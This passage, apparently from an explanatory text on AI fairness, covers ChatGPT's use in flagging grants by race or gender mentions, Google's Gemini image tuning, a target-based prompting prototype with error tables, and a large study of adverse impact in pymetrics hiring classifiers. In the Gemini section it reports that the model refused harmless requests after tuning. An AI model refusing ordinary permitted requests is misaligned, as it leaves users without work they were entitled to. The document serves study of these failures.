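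*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT often flagged grants merely because their descriptions mentioned a race or gender. For example, it flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the resulting terminations unconstitutional. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) states that more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, were terminated. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context, but the court held the government responsible for the classifications it had adopted.

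This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's own assumptions, because the words "at all" encourage a yes for even a slight connection. But it shows that officials acted on a model's interpretation of a term nobody had defined. ChatGPT was a decider here, judging one description at a time.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Other failures become public because users can see the output. In early February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people. Google paused the feature about three weeks later, after the app produced the racially varied historical soldiers mentioned earlier. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

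Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, including historical scenes and requests that named a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". Raghavan also says the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

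Google's goal of showing a range of people was reasonable for football players. It was also a group-level goal, since a range is a property of a set of pictures. The mistake was to pursue it for every request. The tuning pushed q(g | r), the share of pictures that should show group g in response to request r, towards a similar mix for every r. Only an image generator that ignores the request could fully achieve that. Difference awareness would have meant varying the football players but not the soldiers.

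Raghavan gives no figures for how often either fault occurred, and he doesn't explain how Google did the tuning. Outsiders therefore can't tell from his account whether the faults came from training, hidden additions to users' prompts or something else.

### Setting a target for each request

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose stating the intended mix openly for each request. They call this target-based prompting. It is a research prototype, so it provides evidence about a possible repair and not about a product in use. It works as follows:

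1. The user sets the target. This can be equal shares for every group, the shares found in a country's or the world's statistics, or any other mix.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, names the relevant groups and gives a percentage for each, along with its sources and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The system saves all of this for later inspection. If the user wants equal shares, it keeps the groups and ignores the percentages.
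3. If GPT-4o has no statistics or low confidence, the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types, about 16.7% each. The user can choose a different fallback. Nizam and Davis don't state how low the confidence has to be.
4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among them to match the target.

In a sample answer for "doctor", the shares were 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For 100 pictures, the system would request 55 of white doctors, 20 of Asian doctors, 6 of Black doctors and 19 of other doctors.

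The researchers tested the method on headshots for 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person". A program then classified each face's skin as light, medium or dark, and they calculated an error:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of pictures in class i and qᵢ is the target share. If the target is one third for each class and the pictures are 70% light, 25% medium and 5% dark, the error is 0.22. The table shows average errors across the occupations for a target of equal shares.

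| Image model | Error with ordinary prompts | Error with target-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Realistic Vision is an old image model. With ordinary prompts, under 2% of its pictures of people in high-status jobs, such as judges and surgeons, showed someone with either of the two darkest skin types. Target-based prompts raised that share to 30%.

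EntiGen, an earlier method that uses fixed variations of the prompt, made Realistic Vision's pictures less balanced than they were with no method. The average error with EntiGen was 0.378, and 78% of the pictures for high-status jobs and 93% for low-status jobs showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that image models respond strongly to a request for dark skin but hardly at all to a request for light skin, which is often their default. A method that doesn't control the number of pictures for each group can therefore produce too many of one group.

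The tests show that the system can steer skin tone, but they don't show that GPT-4o's percentages are right. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that errors in those percentages can carry over into the pictures. GPT-4o also estimates the confidence score itself. The system follows a lopsided target just as readily. When the target was 80% Black, 86% of the pictures had the darkest skin type.

Choosing to use statistics is a judgment about fairness. For "a person suspected of a crime", the researchers rejected arrest records as a target because they partly reflect how police behave, and used equal shares of each skin type instead. Statistics about doctors could face a similar objection, since they partly reflect who had the chance to study medicine.

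It isn't clear that the method would have prevented Gemini's mistake, because the tests included no historical scenes. If a user asked for German soldiers in 1943 and GPT-4o had low confidence in its figures, the method would by default request all six skin types equally. That would repeat the mistake, although the saved record would show why it happened.

### Four million job applications

The largest study of automated screening in use is about a conventional classifier, not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applicants had played online games, made by the company pymetrics, that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current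 employees from those of random people in its database. It then used the classifier to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for adverse impact, the standard that US regulators use to decide whether a gap in selection rates deserves investigation. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = s_g / s_top

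Adverse impact requires a ratio below 0.8, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The gap must also be statistically significant, meaning that z is at least 1.96:

z = (s_top − s_g) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_g + 1/n_top)]

Here n_g and n_top are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. The rule resembles a loose form of demographic parity. A finding of adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

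Across all jobs, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had also found no adverse impact in pooled data. But US guidelines test for adverse impact in each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%.

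Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the first of these percentages as 26% of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.7%. Neither figure is the share who lost a recommendation because of the gap. If every group had been recommended at the top group's rate for the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed, about 7% of all their applications. For Asian applicants the number is 29,320, or about 4%.

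The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier before using it. The study doesn't establish why gaps remained. One possible reason is that applicants differed from the people the company had used to check its classifiers.

### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out overall. The résumé experiments found that gaps for women also ran in opposite directions in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

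A gap can also disappear without an opposite one. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of ten jobs, and only one job treats them differently:

| Jobs | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs together | 540 of 900 | 540 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Tenth job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All ten pooled | 570 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

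Dilution of this kind probably matters more in the pymetrics data than cancellation, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

An audit of a language model should report results for each job as well as overall. New York City's guidance on its 2021 law about hiring algorithms seems to favor combined results. Bommasani and colleagues read the guidance's worked example as merging a vendor's data from many employers.

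When an auditor tests hundreds of jobs separately, some will fail by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.62%. Jobs with few applicants are also hard to test on their own. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of all applicants hadn't reported it. They think the true extent of adverse impact is probably larger than they could measure.

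### Many employers, one vendor

When employers rely on one vendor, the same person can also fail everywhere they apply. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21) got no recommendation at all, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. That is a small group, but the pattern also held for other numbers of applications. Employers that share a language model might create the same problem, though this study can't show that they do.

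The data also don't show who would have done the job well or whom the employers finally hired. Even so, few outsiders have seen this much of a screening system. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, points out that the researchers had this access only because pymetrics agreed to share its records. The agreement let the company remove confidential information before publication but not block the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
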